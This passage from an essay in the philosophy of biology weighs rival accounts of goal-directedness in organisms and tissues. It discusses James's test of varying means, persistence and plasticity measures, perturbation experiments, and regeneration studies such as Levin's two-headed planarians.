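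Sultan replies in the same essay that DiFrisco and Gawne misunderstood the proposal. She says there is "nothing supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" about agency, which she regards as the physical outcome of natural processes, without conscious desire or intention. She also regards its existence as a testable hypothesis. Her reply clearly rejects the psychological half of the dilemma but doesn't challenge the second premise. It also makes the other half more pressing, because if agency involves no psychology and has evolved, she needs a case where it predicts something that adaptation and known mechanisms don't.

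The two-legged goat is the best candidate so far, since selection can't have supplied the details of its new body. DiFrisco and Gawne could answer, much as Coyne's blog does, that selection supplied muscles and bones that respond to use. An experiment might separate the two accounts if someone could list those responses in advance, use them to predict how an injured animal would develop, and then find that it did better than predicted. Nobody appears to have done this, so DiFrisco and Gawne's charge that agency lacks a research programme is fair for now, although a concept can acquire one later. They say that psychological explanations could still prove useful in biology if they made predictions that others could check.

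### Moving a system to another place

Bourrat and Barron take a middle position. They agree that physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything an organism does, and they call goal-directedness that can be explained this way weak teleology. Strong teleology would be a phenomenon that only a goal could explain, and they see no place for it in biology. To find candidates for weak teleology, they use the test described earlier, which is whether a thing could maintain itself and reproduce after a random move within its normal environment.

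A human gene fails because cells start copying DNA at sites called origins of replication, and a single gene generally has none. Outside the nucleus, nothing would repair it, and the cell might destroy it as foreign. A whole chromosome does contain origins, so it can pass if its environment is the nucleus but not if it is the whole cell. Free-living cells pass easily. Many cells in an animal's body would also survive a move within the body, and some would divide there, although a long motor neuron would not.

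A piece of tissue usually can't survive being moved on its own. A skin graft, for example, dies unless enough blood vessels supply it. Most whole organisms can be moved without being reconnected to a supply, and so can a honeybee colony, as beekeepers find when they move their hives.

Bourrat and Barron use these results to warn against crediting a part with a goal that belongs to the whole. The warning is useful, but the test depends heavily on what counts as the normal environment, and they admit that this choice is partly arbitrary. They say that an organoid, a small organ-like structure grown from stem cells, fails the test because it thrives in its culture dish but would die if placed at random in the laboratory. A goldfish would also die in most parts of a laboratory, but it passes because we count water, not the whole room, as its environment. If we counted the warm, nutrient-filled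 dish as the organoid's environment, the organoid might well survive being moved within it.

A further problem with tissues is that Bourrat and Barron consider only two goals, survival and reproduction, while Levin claims that a salamander's stump has the goal of growing a leg of a certain shape. The stump could contain a complete record of that leg and still die without a blood supply, and a tissue could survive on its own but grow into a shapeless lump. Bourrat and Barron note that tissue grafts succeed in planarians, the flatworms that Levin studies, and that small animals depend less on blood vessels to move resources around. So a tissue can pass or fail the test because of how resources reach it, which has little to do with whether it pursues a shape.

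So it is circular to use the test to show that tissues have no goals, since the test assumes that only something self-sufficient can have goals. It is fairer as a test of whether a goal is a system's own, in Moreno and Mossio's sense, because they also tie goals to self-maintenance. Even then, it has odd results. A mule can look after itself but can't reproduce, and Bourrat and Barron aren't consistent about whether a candidate must do both. A worker bee would do badly alone, yet her flight to a patch of flowers is as good an example of goal-directed behaviour as anything the colony does.

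Bourrat and Barron's position also poses little challenge to DiFrisco and Gawne's. Bourrat and Barron say that their test resembles the ones biologists use to identify units of selection, the things natural selection acts on. DiFrisco and Gawne had already considered whether "agent" just means a unit of selection, and they replied that biologists can hardly have neglected something they have studied for decades. The two pairs disagree about whether talk of goals is worth keeping as a shorthand. Bourrat and Barron think it is, and they warn against both an irrational fear of such language and applying it to everything.

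### Direction from a surrounding field

On a second middle position, the source of direction lies outside the system. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, argue that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger structure that guides it, which they call a field. A sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched follows the Earth's magnetic field. Because that field is present wherever the turtle goes, it can guide the turtle back after a current carries it off course, which explains the turtle's persistence, and guide it from many starting points, which explains its plasticity.

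Their account always involves three levels: the guided thing, the field above it, and the mechanisms below it that let it respond. In an embryo, a gradient of gene activity can guide the cells within it, and each cell can in turn act as a field for the molecules inside it. The field therefore has to be outside the thing it guides, but it can be inside the organism. On this view, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and even a ball in a bowl has a little, because the bowl guides it.

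Babcock and McShea think mechanistic explanations of goal-directedness are incomplete because they cover only the parts of a system. Their example is a dung beetle that rolls its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. At night, beetles that could see the Milky Way moved in straight lines, but beetles became disoriented when researchers blocked their view of the sky with small shields. The galaxy isn't part of the beetle, so a study of the beetle's nerves and muscles alone would leave out what guides it. But according to *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which applies the same theory, the beetle also needs its visual system, nerves and motor controls to move away from the pile.

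This is a good objection to anyone who looks only inside the animal, but DiFrisco and Gawne include an organism's surroundings in a mechanism when they make a difference, and blocking the beetle's view is the kind of controlled disturbance they recommend. Field theory does contradict their third premise, because it treats a turtle, a fern growing towards the light and a cell in an embryo as alike in being guided by a field. But it treats rainwater running down a bank into a lake the same way, so being guided by a field can't be what makes living things special.

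Levin and Resnik answer that fields are helpful but "do not suffice". Cells have to interpret a field, and how they do so depends on their past experience and the states they prefer. The turtles support this answer, because turtles that hatched on different beaches can swim through the same magnetic field and go to different places. The field alone therefore can't determine where a turtle is going, and something in the turtle must mark one beach as its destination. Likewise, a beetle could use the Milky Way just as well to roll its ball in the opposite direction.

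Babcock and McShea could reply that a turtle's memory of its beach is a field that guides its muscles, since they already count wants and intentions as fields that guide behaviour. But then "field" would cover what Okasha would call an inner representation of the end state, and the theory would no longer explain much about where direction comes from. For tissues, it would be more informative to put cells with different histories into the same gradient or voltage pattern and see whether they build the same thing. If they did, the field would be mostly responsible for the result. If they built different things, at least part of what specifies the result would have to be in the cells.

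### Five questions in dispute

All these writers accept that some physical mechanism underlies whatever a cell or an animal does, and none of them thinks that a cell deliberates as a person does. They disagree about the following questions:

1. What separates a goal from a state in which a system merely ends up? Babcock and McShea give even the ball in the bowl a small degree of goal-directedness, whereas DiFrisco and Gawne require either adaptation or a mental representation.
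2. When a tissue regrows a missing part, does anything in the tissue store the finished shape? Levin and Resnik think so. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept it as one more mechanism.
3. Can we measure how well a system pursues a goal, in a way that doesn't depend on the observer's choice of goal?
4. Can something have a goal if natural selection never favoured that goal in its ancestors? The first premise of DiFrisco and Gawne's argument implies that it can't, unless it has a mind.
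5. If every part of a system follows a local rule, does a goal of the whole explain anything that the rules don't?

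## Telling a goal from an end state

A ball in a bowl, a swimming bacterium and a regrowing leg all reach an end state reliably, so we can't tell from reliability alone which of them has a goal. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James proposed a stricter criterion based on what a thing does when something gets in its way, and he used it to decide which actions belong to psychology.

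### When the way is blocked

Iron filings on a table fly to a nearby magnet and stick to it. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings stay pressed against the card, even though they could reach the magnet by moving around its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. As James puts it, Romeo's end is fixed and his path can change indefinitely, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether it reaches the magnet depends on accidents.

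He makes the same contrast with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles blown into the bottom of a pail rise to the surface, but if an upside-down jar full of water stands over them, they lodge under the glass. A frog that is short of breath also swims straight up and meets the glass. It then explores, goes back down and comes out under the rim, so it has to move away from the air to reach it.

The filings already have persistence, since a filing knocked aside flies back, and plasticity, since filings reach the magnet from every direction. But a thing can have both and still have only one way of moving. To vary its means, it must do something different when that way fails.

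Physiologists had already used this idea in experiments. If they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, it wiped the acid off with its right foot. If they amputated that foot, the frog sometimes just swung the stump through the air, but it often used its left foot instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere trigger mechanism would only swing the stump. James reports their argument without endorsing it. His caution is sensible, because the frog's spinal cord might contain two reflexes, with the second starting when the skin stays irritated. The frog would then switch feet even though nothing inside it specified a clean knee. James thought that an idea of the end helps determine what intelligent agents do, but switching feet isn't enough to show that the frog has such an idea.

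### Scoring persistence and plasticity

It is easier to measure the weaker properties than to find out whether a system varies its means. Lee and McShea's formula for persistence is:

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

N is the number of moves the thing makes, and G is the number that take it closer to the goal. R is the probability that a move would do so by chance. P is 1 if every move leads towards the goal and 0 if the thing does no better than chance. On an open line, R is 0.5 because half of the possible moves lead each way. Edges change R, and in a corner where every possible move leads towards the goal, R is 1 and the formula gives no answer, since even random moves would lead there.

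For plasticity, one plots the length of the path against the distance at which it started and fits a straight line with slope S:

Q = 1/S

Something that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1, so its plasticity (Q) is also 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds five metres to the path, Q is 0.2. Lee and McShea imagine a person who zigzags finely towards a goal, with nearly every step bringing him slightly closer. He has high persistence and low plasticity. Someone who mostly dithers but occasionally makes a long, straight dash has low persistence and high plasticity.

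Their bacterial data came from film of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a chemical attractant at one end only. They noted each cell's position every half second and counted the moves up the gradient. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel. With R at 0.5, this means only about 52 of every 100 moves went up the gradient.

A marble released at the side of a bowl of honey slides straight to the bottom. Every move takes it closer, and its path is exactly as long as its starting distance from the bottom, so it scores 1 on both measures. The bacterium scores far worse, although most biologists would call it, and not the marble, goal-directed. Lee and McShea designed the measures for comparing systems already accepted as goal-directed, so this result does not refute them. The measures also require an observer to name the goal first, because otherwise the moves towards it can't be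 counted.

### Ends that nobody would call goals

Cows, like the marble, return to an end state that need not be a goal. A cow that jumps or stumbles off a bank comes back to the ground, whatever height it started from. Death is a more awkward case, as DiFrisco and Gawne noted, because every animal reaches it, whatever its starting point and however many narrow escapes it has had.

An account of goals has to allow for failure, so it must distinguish a system's goal from the state the system ends up in. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, trace the problem of telling them apart to the idea that a goal is simply an attractor. If it were, whatever state a system ended up in would be its goal, and the system could never fail. A gazelle killed by a cheetah, for example, would have achieved its goal.

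The test of varying means easily excludes the cow. Gravity presses a cow on a platform against the boards, just as the magnet presses the filings against the card. Death is harder to exclude. A vet who cures a dog's infection blocks one route to death, but some years later the dog dies of heart disease. The end appears to be fixed while the means vary.

The difference is that Romeo climbs because there is a wall, whereas curing the infection did nothing to bring on the heart disease. James's criterion therefore needs more than several routes to the same place. Blocking one route must cause the system to take another, as his examples already suggest.

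### Repairs to the definition

Requiring a goal-directed system to use its own energy also excludes the marble. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow included this condition in their definition of active behaviour. Newman, Benítez and colleagues make a related distinction within the cell in *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*. They compare the diffusion of small molecules into a cell to a ball rolling down a slope, whereas taking in nutrients against a gradient is an evolved process that the cell has to power.

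Energy use is a poor way to tell a goal from an end state, however. A clockwork car that has run into a wall keeps using energy until its spring runs down. The male antechinus, a marsupial that dies from the stress of its breeding season, uses a great deal of energy before it dies, so requiring energy use doesn't rule out death as a goal either. And a gull gliding home on the wind uses very little energy, even though getting home is its goal.

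Francis Heylighen, a researcher in cybernetics, limits goals to the attractors of systems far from equilibrium, which a constant flow of energy or matter keeps from settling into balance with their surroundings. This rules out the marble at rest, and also death, since a dead body is on its way to equilibrium. A live cow is far from equilibrium, so the limit rules out its nearness to the ground only if it applies to that state as well as to the cow. A dead cow stays on the ground too, so the state doesn't depend on being far from equilibrium.

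Some things that meet Heylighen's condition have no goals. A candle flame regains its shape after a puff of air, and it lasts only as long as wax and oxygen reach it. Barandiaran and Rama mention vortices and convection cells as other simple structures that a flow of energy sustains. Goals that stay achieved without further effort are also a problem for the condition. A bird's finished nest keeps its shape with no supply of energy, so the condition has to apply to the bird's activity and not to the nest. The condition may well be true of everything that has a goal, but it isn't enough to identify which of a system's steady states are its goals.

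Detours away from the end state seem to be better evidence of a goal, because neither the filings nor the bubbles can make one. The evidence is stronger if the system makes a detour only when the direct route is blocked, and if it finds the way round more often than random movement would. Without these conditions, the River Niger would also count, since it rises some 240 km from the Atlantic and flows inland towards the Sahara before it turns back to the sea. *E. coli* moves away from the attractant almost half of the time because it tumbles at random, and the detours of *Portia* spiders need only one simple rule.

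Barandiaran and Rama ask for more than this. On their account, an agent compensates for small disturbances and tries an alternative when an obstacle stops it. If it fails, it adjusts what it did, tries something else or gives up in favour of another goal that makes sense for it. They contrast this with blind repetition, as when a faulty washing machine keeps running the same programme. Repetition can be sensible, since people often have to knock on a door more than once. They add that someone who gets what they were apparently after and carries on exactly as before may have been after something else.

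Switching to a new means of reaching an end state isn't always evidence of a goal. A hospital's backup generator starts when the mains supply fails, but only because an engineer foresaw that failure. The system's response to an obstacle that nobody and nothing had prepared it for would be more informative. Newman and colleagues similarly suggest that cells can show agency when experimenters put them in settings unlike any in their evolutionary history.

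A river is a useful check on this suggestion too. When a landslide dams a valley, the water rises and spills out by a route it has never taken before. The landslide caused the change, and no designer or ancestor prepared the river for it. But the river does not aim for the sea, because it flows downhill even when that leads elsewhere. Some rivers dry up in an inland basin, though only a low ridge may separate them from a valley that leads to the coast. So the obstacle has to be one for which the rival descriptions, here "flows downhill" and "heads for the sea", predict different behaviour.

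### Several goals for one behaviour

A swallow that flies south reaches warmth, insects, longer days and a particular part of Africa. Any of these could be its goal, and watching more swallows make the same journey won't show which, because every bird reaches all four together. Okasha argues more generally that a system's actual behaviour leaves its goal "heavily underdetermined". He grants that it may help to consider what the system would do in other circumstances, but thinks it better to look directly for causes inside the system.

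One reason for his preference is that philosophers have had little success defining goal-directedness by what a system would do. Tugby, in *The property of goal-directedness*, finds it hard to give such a definition that isn't circular, trivial or open to counterexamples. Designing an experiment is easier, because it only has to distinguish between the few goals that someone has seriously proposed, not cover every possible case. For plankton that rise and sink each day, artificial lamps make this possible by changing the light without changing the oxygen or the predators.

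The biochemist Julius Adler did something similar for *E. coli* in 1969. He put thin glass tubes containing various chemicals into a suspension of the bacteria and counted the cells that swam in. They swam towards some chemicals that they couldn't metabolise and ignored some that they could. In nature, finding food and finding something that binds to the receptors usually go together. Adler's experiment separated the two, and the bacteria swam towards what bound to their receptors. Lee and McShea's bacteria did the same when they persisted towards the attractant in the channel, which cells can't metabolise.

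Someone who thinks the goal is food can still call this a mistake, like that of the insects on the car bonnets. But they could explain away any result this way unless something else distinguishes a mistaken search for food from a successful search for binding.

One could look for the difference with a version of the lever test for rats, which Okasha takes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. The test checks whether behaviour changes when its outcome loses its value. For bacteria, one could keep some cells in the useless attractant without food and others equally hungry without the attractant, let both groups readapt in plain water, and compare how strongly the attractant draws them. If the goal is food, the cells kept in the attractant might come to approach it less, because they got no benefit from it. But the known machinery of chemotaxis compares levels of attractant and keeps no record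 of whether an attractant was nourishing, so these cells would probably approach it as before.

If so, treating food as the cell's goal doesn't help predict where it will swim next. Treating receptor binding as the goal gives better predictions, but it isn't quite right either, because the cell's feedback holds receptor activity steady, not the amount of binding. *E. coli* is most accurately described as climbing gradients of whatever binds in the right way. Selection favoured this because such chemicals were usually useful. Getting food is then the function of the behaviour, much as escaping predators may be the function of the plankton's.

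A thermostat can be fooled in the same way. If someone holds a candle under its sensor, the heater stays off while the room gets cold. An observer who took the goal to be a warm room would wrongly expect the heater to come on. Taking the goal to be a certain sensor reading gives the right prediction with or without the candle.

### How to run a perturbation test

A perturbation test puts these points together. The steps below apply it to the frog under the jar:

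1. Name the rival goals before the experiment, and say what would count as reaching each one. The frog might be trying to swim upwards, to reach a water surface or to get oxygen.
2. Find a situation in which these goals call for different actions. Under the jar, swimming upwards keeps the frog against the glass, whereas reaching the open surface requires it to go down first. To separate the surface from the oxygen, the experimenter could leave a pocket of nitrogen at the top of the jar. A frog that wanted only a surface would stop there.
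3. Block the usual route and leave at least one other route open. If there is no way out, a failure says nothing about what the frog was trying to do.
4. Include an obstacle that is new to the frog and to its ancestors, such as a clear plastic maze below the rim. Ponds contain logs and roots, so frogs may have evolved a standard response to a simple ceiling.
5. Compare the frog with a fixed routine. A simulated frog could go through a set sequence of movements whenever it meets an obstacle, and another could turn at random. The experimenter then counts how often each of them gets out in the same time.

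The comparison matters most for James's own example, because he describes the frog as restlessly exploring until it finds the way out, and random exploration would also find it eventually. Friedrich Goltz found that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often escaped too. His result shows that the skill doesn't depend on that part of the brain, but it doesn't show whether the frogs searched better than chance.

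Relying on one kind of obstacle is also risky, as a well-known mistake by human infants shows. In the version that Barandiaran and Rama describe, an adult hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds, infants aged 8 to 12 months typically reach for A again. A fixed routine of reaching for A would produce the same mistake, but it is hard to believe that the infant doesn't want the toy. Infants do significantly better at B when they search standing up instead of sitting. An experimenter who tested only seated infants could easily mistake a limit on their control of movement for the absence of a goal.

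### What ten trials can settle

Suppose a biologist blocks an animal's usual route to food in ten trials, using a different obstacle each time, and the animal reaches the food in eight. Before the experiment, the biologist predicted that the animal would succeed with probability 0.9 in each trial if it was pursuing the food and 0.2 if it was following a fixed routine.

The evidence for one hypothesis over the other is the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the result. The number of ways to arrange eight successes among ten trials is the same for both, so it cancels:

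(0.9^8 × 0.1^2)/(0.2^8 × 0.8^2) ≈ 2,600

Each success is 4.5 times as probable if the animal is pursuing the food, and each failure is 8 times as probable if it is following the routine. Eight successes multiply the odds in favour of the goal by about 168,000, and two failures divide them by 64. A sceptic who first thought the routine 100 times as likely as the goal should now think the goal about 26 times as likely.

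The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they would not be if the animal learned from one obstacle how to get past the next. It also depends heavily on the success rate assumed for the fixed routine, so it is worth measuring that rate instead of guessing it. If the obstacles were so easy that a fixed routine would get past them 60 per cent of the time, the same eight successes would favour the goal by only 1.6 to 1.

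Now suppose someone proposes a feedback mechanism that also gives the animal a 0.9 chance of success in each trial. The ratio is then 1, so neither this result nor a thousand more trials of the same kind would favour the goal over the mechanism.

So a perturbation test may not settle the dispute between defenders of agency and their critics. A result of 2,600 to 1 counts strongly against a fixed routine, but the mechanisms DiFrisco and Gawne describe can be flexible, and Walsh and Fulda agree that some mechanism is at work. Both sides can accept the eight successes and still disagree about whether appealing to a goal explains them.

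A more detailed mechanism would be easier to test. If it specifies what the animal senses and how it responds, an experimenter can find obstacles that should defeat the animal, as the candle defeats the thermostat. If the animal gets past those too, the mechanism is wrong or incomplete. Critics could then propose a better one, but defenders of agency would deserve some credit for predicting the result first, provided they had named the goal in advance.

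A biologist could also intervene inside the system by rewriting the state that is supposed to specify the end. If the state does specify it, the system should pursue the new end, and do so by a new route when the usual one is blocked. Blocking routes from the outside cannot replace this test, because a system that reaches its end by local rules might get past the same obstacles without storing the end anywhere.

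## Whether regenerating tissues store a target shape

Michael Levin's laboratory claims to have rewritten a state inside flatworms that specifies their body shape. Some worms grew a head at each end after a few days in a drug. The researchers later cut off both heads, and both grew back in plain water. Levin argues that growing tissue moves through morphospace, the space of possible body shapes, towards a stored target, and that an experimenter can change this target without changing any genes.

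The usual definition of target morphology doesn't require a record. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, define it as the anatomical arrangement that, once the animal reaches it, makes growth and remodelling stop. Every attractor in morphospace fits this description, so a body that stops growing at the right shape is no evidence of a record. Nor is the familiar fact that development is robust, meaning that embryos usually turn out normal despite small disturbances. If tissue does store a target, one would also expect results such as these:

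1. A part that starts in the wrong place reaches the right one by a route that normal development doesn't use.
2. Growth depends on the shape of the whole, so an animal doesn't regrow a part that it already has.
3. After a brief change to the record, the tissue builds a new shape and restores that shape after injury, although its genes are the same.

Local rules can also produce some of these results, so each experiment needs to be compared with a rival explanation. The most general rival is that tissue has several stable states, or attractors, and merely switches between them.

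### Tadpoles with displaced faces

Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, gave frog embryos malformed faces and tracked the facial parts as the tadpoles grew. They caused the malformations by disabling a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes, according to Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*. Only some of the defects went away. The jaws and branchial arches, which support the gills, returned towards their normal shapes and positions, and displaced parts moved in ways that normal ones do not.

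This excludes a fixed programme of movements. If every jaw moved the same distance in the same direction, a jaw that started too far left would finish too far left. Vandenberg and colleagues proposed that facial structures use a "measuring mechanism" to adjust their positions relative to nearby organs. But a part that measures only its surroundings doesn't need a record of the whole face. For example, the jaw might move until it is a certain distance from the eye, and the eye until it is a certain distance from the nostril. The normal face would then be the arrangement that satisfies all the local rules at once, which would make it an attractor.

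The stored-target and attractor explanations both predict that a displaced jaw will return. Their predictions would differ if an experimenter could shift the jaw, eye and nostril together. The distances between the three would still be normal, so these local rules would leave them in their new positions, whereas tissue with a record of the whole face should move them back.

Pinet and colleagues, from a different laboratory at the same university, found that tadpoles can correct defects with several causes. They produced malformed faces in four ways and compared tadpoles at stage 45, when feeding starts, with tadpoles at stage 49, when the hind legs are still buds. After treatment with the drug thioridazine, more than 60 per cent had severely malformed cartilage at the earlier stage and only 13 per cent at the later one. After ethanol, the share fell from 24 to 12 per cent. A molecule that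 hinders cartilage formation left about 80 per cent with noticeable defects at first and 43 per cent later. But after treatment with the drug ICI 118,551, at least 90 per cent had severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage. The tadpoles could reshape cartilage but apparently could not replace missing pieces.

Correction was also uneven within a single face. A tadpole with two misshapen eyes sometimes repaired only one. When the researchers injected the cartilage-hindering molecule on the left side, the right corner of the mouth moved closer to its normal position while the left corner moved farther away. Untreated tadpoles also became more alike as they grew, which suggests that correction is a normal part of growth rather than a response to severe damage.

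Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared defects caused by thioridazine with those caused by ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. The thioridazine defects largely disappeared, but the ivermectin defects persisted or worsened. In the thioridazine tadpoles, one muscle recovered although the corresponding cartilage did not fully recover. Each shape measurement came from a single experiment with 15 to 30 animals per group. Jones and colleagues also counted a feature as corrected once it no longer differed significantly from that of untreated tadpoles, which can happen without any correction if the measurements are noisy.

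If one record of the whole face guided all these tissues, muscle and cartilage should usually recover together. Levin could answer that some tissues are better than others at carrying out the same instructions, or that ivermectin damages the record itself. Either may be true, but the theory will fit any outcome unless someone can say beforehand which drugs damage the record.

Another experiment by Pinet and colleagues suggests a better test. Pergolide, a drug that mimics dopamine, prevented displaced nostrils from returning to their normal angle, although the eyes still recovered. It also shifted the nostrils of tadpoles whose faces had been normal. The drug may disturb growth, or it may change the angle at which the nostrils settle. Displacing the nostrils of drugged tadpoles in both directions could help distinguish these possibilities. If the nostrils converged on the new angle from both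 sides, the drug would have moved a setpoint, or at least an attractor.

Tissues also fail to correct some large errors. Levin describes tadpoles with no eyes on their heads and one eye on the tail. The eye can connect to the spinal cord, and the tadpoles see well enough with it to learn a task that involves colours. But the eye stays on the tail, although a stored record of a normal tadpole's shape would not include an eye there. Whatever corrects faces must therefore correct only some errors.

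### The same shape from different materials

In 1945 the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser described newt larvae with extra sets of chromosomes. Extra chromosomes make cells larger, but these larvae were about the usual size because they had fewer cells. A kidney tubule in cross-section is normally a ring of several cells around a channel. In the newts with larger cells, fewer cells made up the ring but the tubule's width hardly changed, even where the cells were largest and a single one could bend around to enclose the channel.

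Levin often cites this case because the embryo reaches the same structure by different means. The case excludes any rule that counts cells, such as one that stops growth when a ring contains eight, but it doesn't exclude rules about physical quantities. For example, a tubule might widen until the tension in its wall balances the pressure of the fluid inside, just as a soap bubble reaches a definite size without a record of its diameter. A stored target and a balance of forces both predict a tubule of normal width here. Pumping extra fluid into the tubule might distinguish the two explanations. Under a simple balance of forces, the tubule would settle at a greater width, whereas tissue with a stored target should narrow it again despite the pressure.

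In 2019 Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues reported a stranger case of tissue reaching the same result by different means. They put planarian flatworms in water containing barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. The worms' heads fell apart, but while still in the barium, the worms grew new heads that tolerated it. Fairly few genes differed in activity between the old and new heads. Planarians probably never encountered so much barium in nature, so they are very unlikely to have evolved a response specific to it.

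This is impressive problem-solving, and Levin's search-efficiency score (K) quantifies it. But it provides little evidence about stored shapes, because the new heads had the usual shape and differed in the chemistry that allows a head to survive. Each cell might have solved the problem alone, by adjusting its channels until its own voltage returned to normal. We would therefore expect the same outcome whether the head had a target or every cell had its own setpoint. If single cells kept in barium changed the activity of the same genes, we would not need to suppose that the head as a whole had a goal.

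### Legs that need only a start

Adult frogs don't normally regrow legs. Levin and Resnik's example of a leg that regrew comes from a 2022 experiment in which Nirosha Murugan and colleagues treated the stumps of adult clawed frogs with a mixture of drugs for a day. The frogs could use the new legs, although these were not complete copies of the originals.

A day of drug treatment can't have specified the bones and muscles of a leg. *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure*, in Physics Today, makes the same point about earlier experiments in which a change of voltage led young frogs to regrow legs with working muscles, touch-sensitive nerves, toes and toenails. It says the change "contained no information about those structures". The Levin Lab's website compares such triggers to calls to a subroutine, a section of a program that runs when another part calls it.

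The comparison is apt, but a subroutine need not contain a description of its result. For example, a program can draw a snowflake by repeating one short rule about angles. Every frog grew legs as a tadpole, so the drugs may have restarted that process. A stored target shape and a switch into a leg-building state would both lead to a long period of growth after a short treatment. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to interfere partway through the growth, for instance by removing part of the new shin or adding extra tissue to it, and see whether later growth corrected the change.

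### Worms with two heads

The two-headed planarians are better evidence than the frogs' legs, because the treatment changed what the animal builds. A piece from the middle of a planarian normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. Durant and colleagues cut such pieces from genetically identical worms and kept them for three days in octanol, an alcohol that blocks the gap junctions between cells. They then moved the pieces to water and scored them on day 21, counting a worm as two-headed if it had at least one eye at each end. Of 593 pieces, 25 per cent grew two heads, 72 per cent looked normal, and about 3 per cent had irregular shapes and no eyes.

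Octanol leaves the worms' tissues within a day, but its effect lasted. The researchers cut 100 of the two-headed worms again in plain water, and all of them regrew two heads. Worms kept regrowing two heads after repeated cuts over months, and even after reproducing by splitting in two.

When the researchers cut 155 of the normal-looking worms in plain water, 23 per cent grew two heads, although the researchers had at first thought that these worms had escaped the drug's effect. Before the cut, the worms had shown no abnormality in their tissues, their stem cells or the activity of the main genes that distinguish head from tail. The difference appeared only with a voltage-sensitive dye, which shows at most about the outer 50 micrometres of the body. Durant and colleagues conclude that the voltage pattern stores the altered body plan. Pieces of two-headed worms could regrow the normal body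 when the researchers soaked them in a drug that blocks an ion pump.

So far, no other experiment on tissue has matched the prediction about rewriting as closely. It is less clear what the octanol changed. About 23 per cent of the normal-looking worms grew two heads after the next cut, but all of them should have if they all held a record of a two-headed body, and none should have if they all held a record of a normal one. One explanation is that about a quarter held a two-headed record and the rest a normal one. The other is that all the worms were in the same unsettled state, in which any cut has a 23 per cent chance of producing two heads.

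More cutting can separate these explanations. Start with 100 normal-looking worms, of which 23 grow two heads after a cut. If the other 77 have normal records, cutting them again should give no two-headed worms. If they are all unsettled, about 18 of the 77 should grow two heads. In the unsettled case, the share of worms that still have one head after *n* cuts is

0.77^n

which is 59 per cent after two cuts and 27 per cent after five.

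Durant and colleagues did further rounds of cutting and report a ratio close to 25 to 75 across all their experiments, which supports the unsettled state. They also found that when they cut a fresh piece in two, one part could grow two heads while the other looked normal. It is hard to see how a single record for the whole piece would produce two different outcomes.

"Memory" is still a fair word for what these worms have, since a past event changed them in a specific and lasting way. Planarian tissue can apparently keep other information too. Levin describes worms that learned to associate a rough patch in a dish with food, were decapitated, and showed recall after growing new heads. But a record that produces one head three times as often as two is not much like a thermostat's setpoint.

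### The Wnt switch

Biologists can also make two-headed planarians by changing the Wnt pathway, a system of chemical signals between cells. Wnt signalling is strong at the worm's tail and weak at its head. In 2008 several laboratories, including those of Peter Reddien and Alejandro Sánchez Alvarado, silenced the gene for beta-catenin, a protein that cells need to respond to these signals. The worms then grew heads where they should have grown tails. Silencing a gene that restrains the pathway produced tails at the front. On this account, a wound makes a tail if Wnt signalling is high and a head if it is low.

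An equation shows how a brief treatment could have a lasting effect on such a choice. Let *x* describe the rear end of a piece, with −1 for a tail and 1 for a head, and suppose that

dx/dt = x − x³

The right side is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so *x* can rest at any of these values. If *x* is slightly above 0, the right side is positive and *x* rises to 1. If *x* is slightly below 0, it falls to −1. Head and tail are therefore attractors, and 0 is the threshold between them. If a drug pushes *x* from −1 to just above 0, *x* will rise to 1 and stay there after the drug is gone, even though the equation hasn't changed. Genes that keep one another active could behave like this, and so could ion channels that respond to the voltage they help to set.

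Such a switch explains why two-headed worms keep growing two heads, but it can't explain the normal-looking worms. Their rear ends became tails, so *x* should have returned to −1 well before day 21, and the next cut should have produced a normal worm. The model needs a third stable state, in which the worm has a tail but its next rear wound starts close enough to the threshold that chance differences would carry some wounds over it. The altered voltage pattern might be this third state.

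In a summary of the work by the Allen Institute, the biologist Fallon Durant says both that bioelectric networks store the body plan and that bioelectric signals can act as a switch. These descriptions are compatible, since every switch stores its own position. But a switch with three positions holds less than two bits of information, and its position doesn't specify how to build what it controls, just as the position of a light switch doesn't specify how to build a lamp.

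If the tissue stored a more detailed target, it should be possible to edit that target in detail, for instance to produce a worm with a third head on its left side or a tail half the usual length. A switch can produce only the shapes for which the tissue already has attractors. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, researchers cut off the heads of another planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*, and briefly blocked its gap junctions with octanol. Some worms grew heads like those of three other species, with corresponding changes in the shape of the brain and the distribution of stem cells. Which head a worm grew was a matter of chance. This result fits a system with a few attractors better, because an experimenter who could write any shape into the tissue could choose which head grew.

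Over several weeks, the altered heads changed back to the species' usual shape, which is harder to interpret. The borrowed shapes may have been only weakly stable, or a record of the normal head may have survived the octanol and eventually guided the tissue back. Recording the voltage pattern throughout would help, because the pattern could be guiding the change only if it returned to normal before the head began to change shape.

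Voltage and Wnt may also be parts of one mechanism. Durant and colleagues left ten pieces in water for two days, by which time a gene typical of tails is normally active at the rear wound, and then put them in octanol for three days. By day five the gene's activity was undetectable in three worms and reduced in another three. The sample was small, but the result suggests that blocking gap junctions can reverse tail development even after tail genes have become active.

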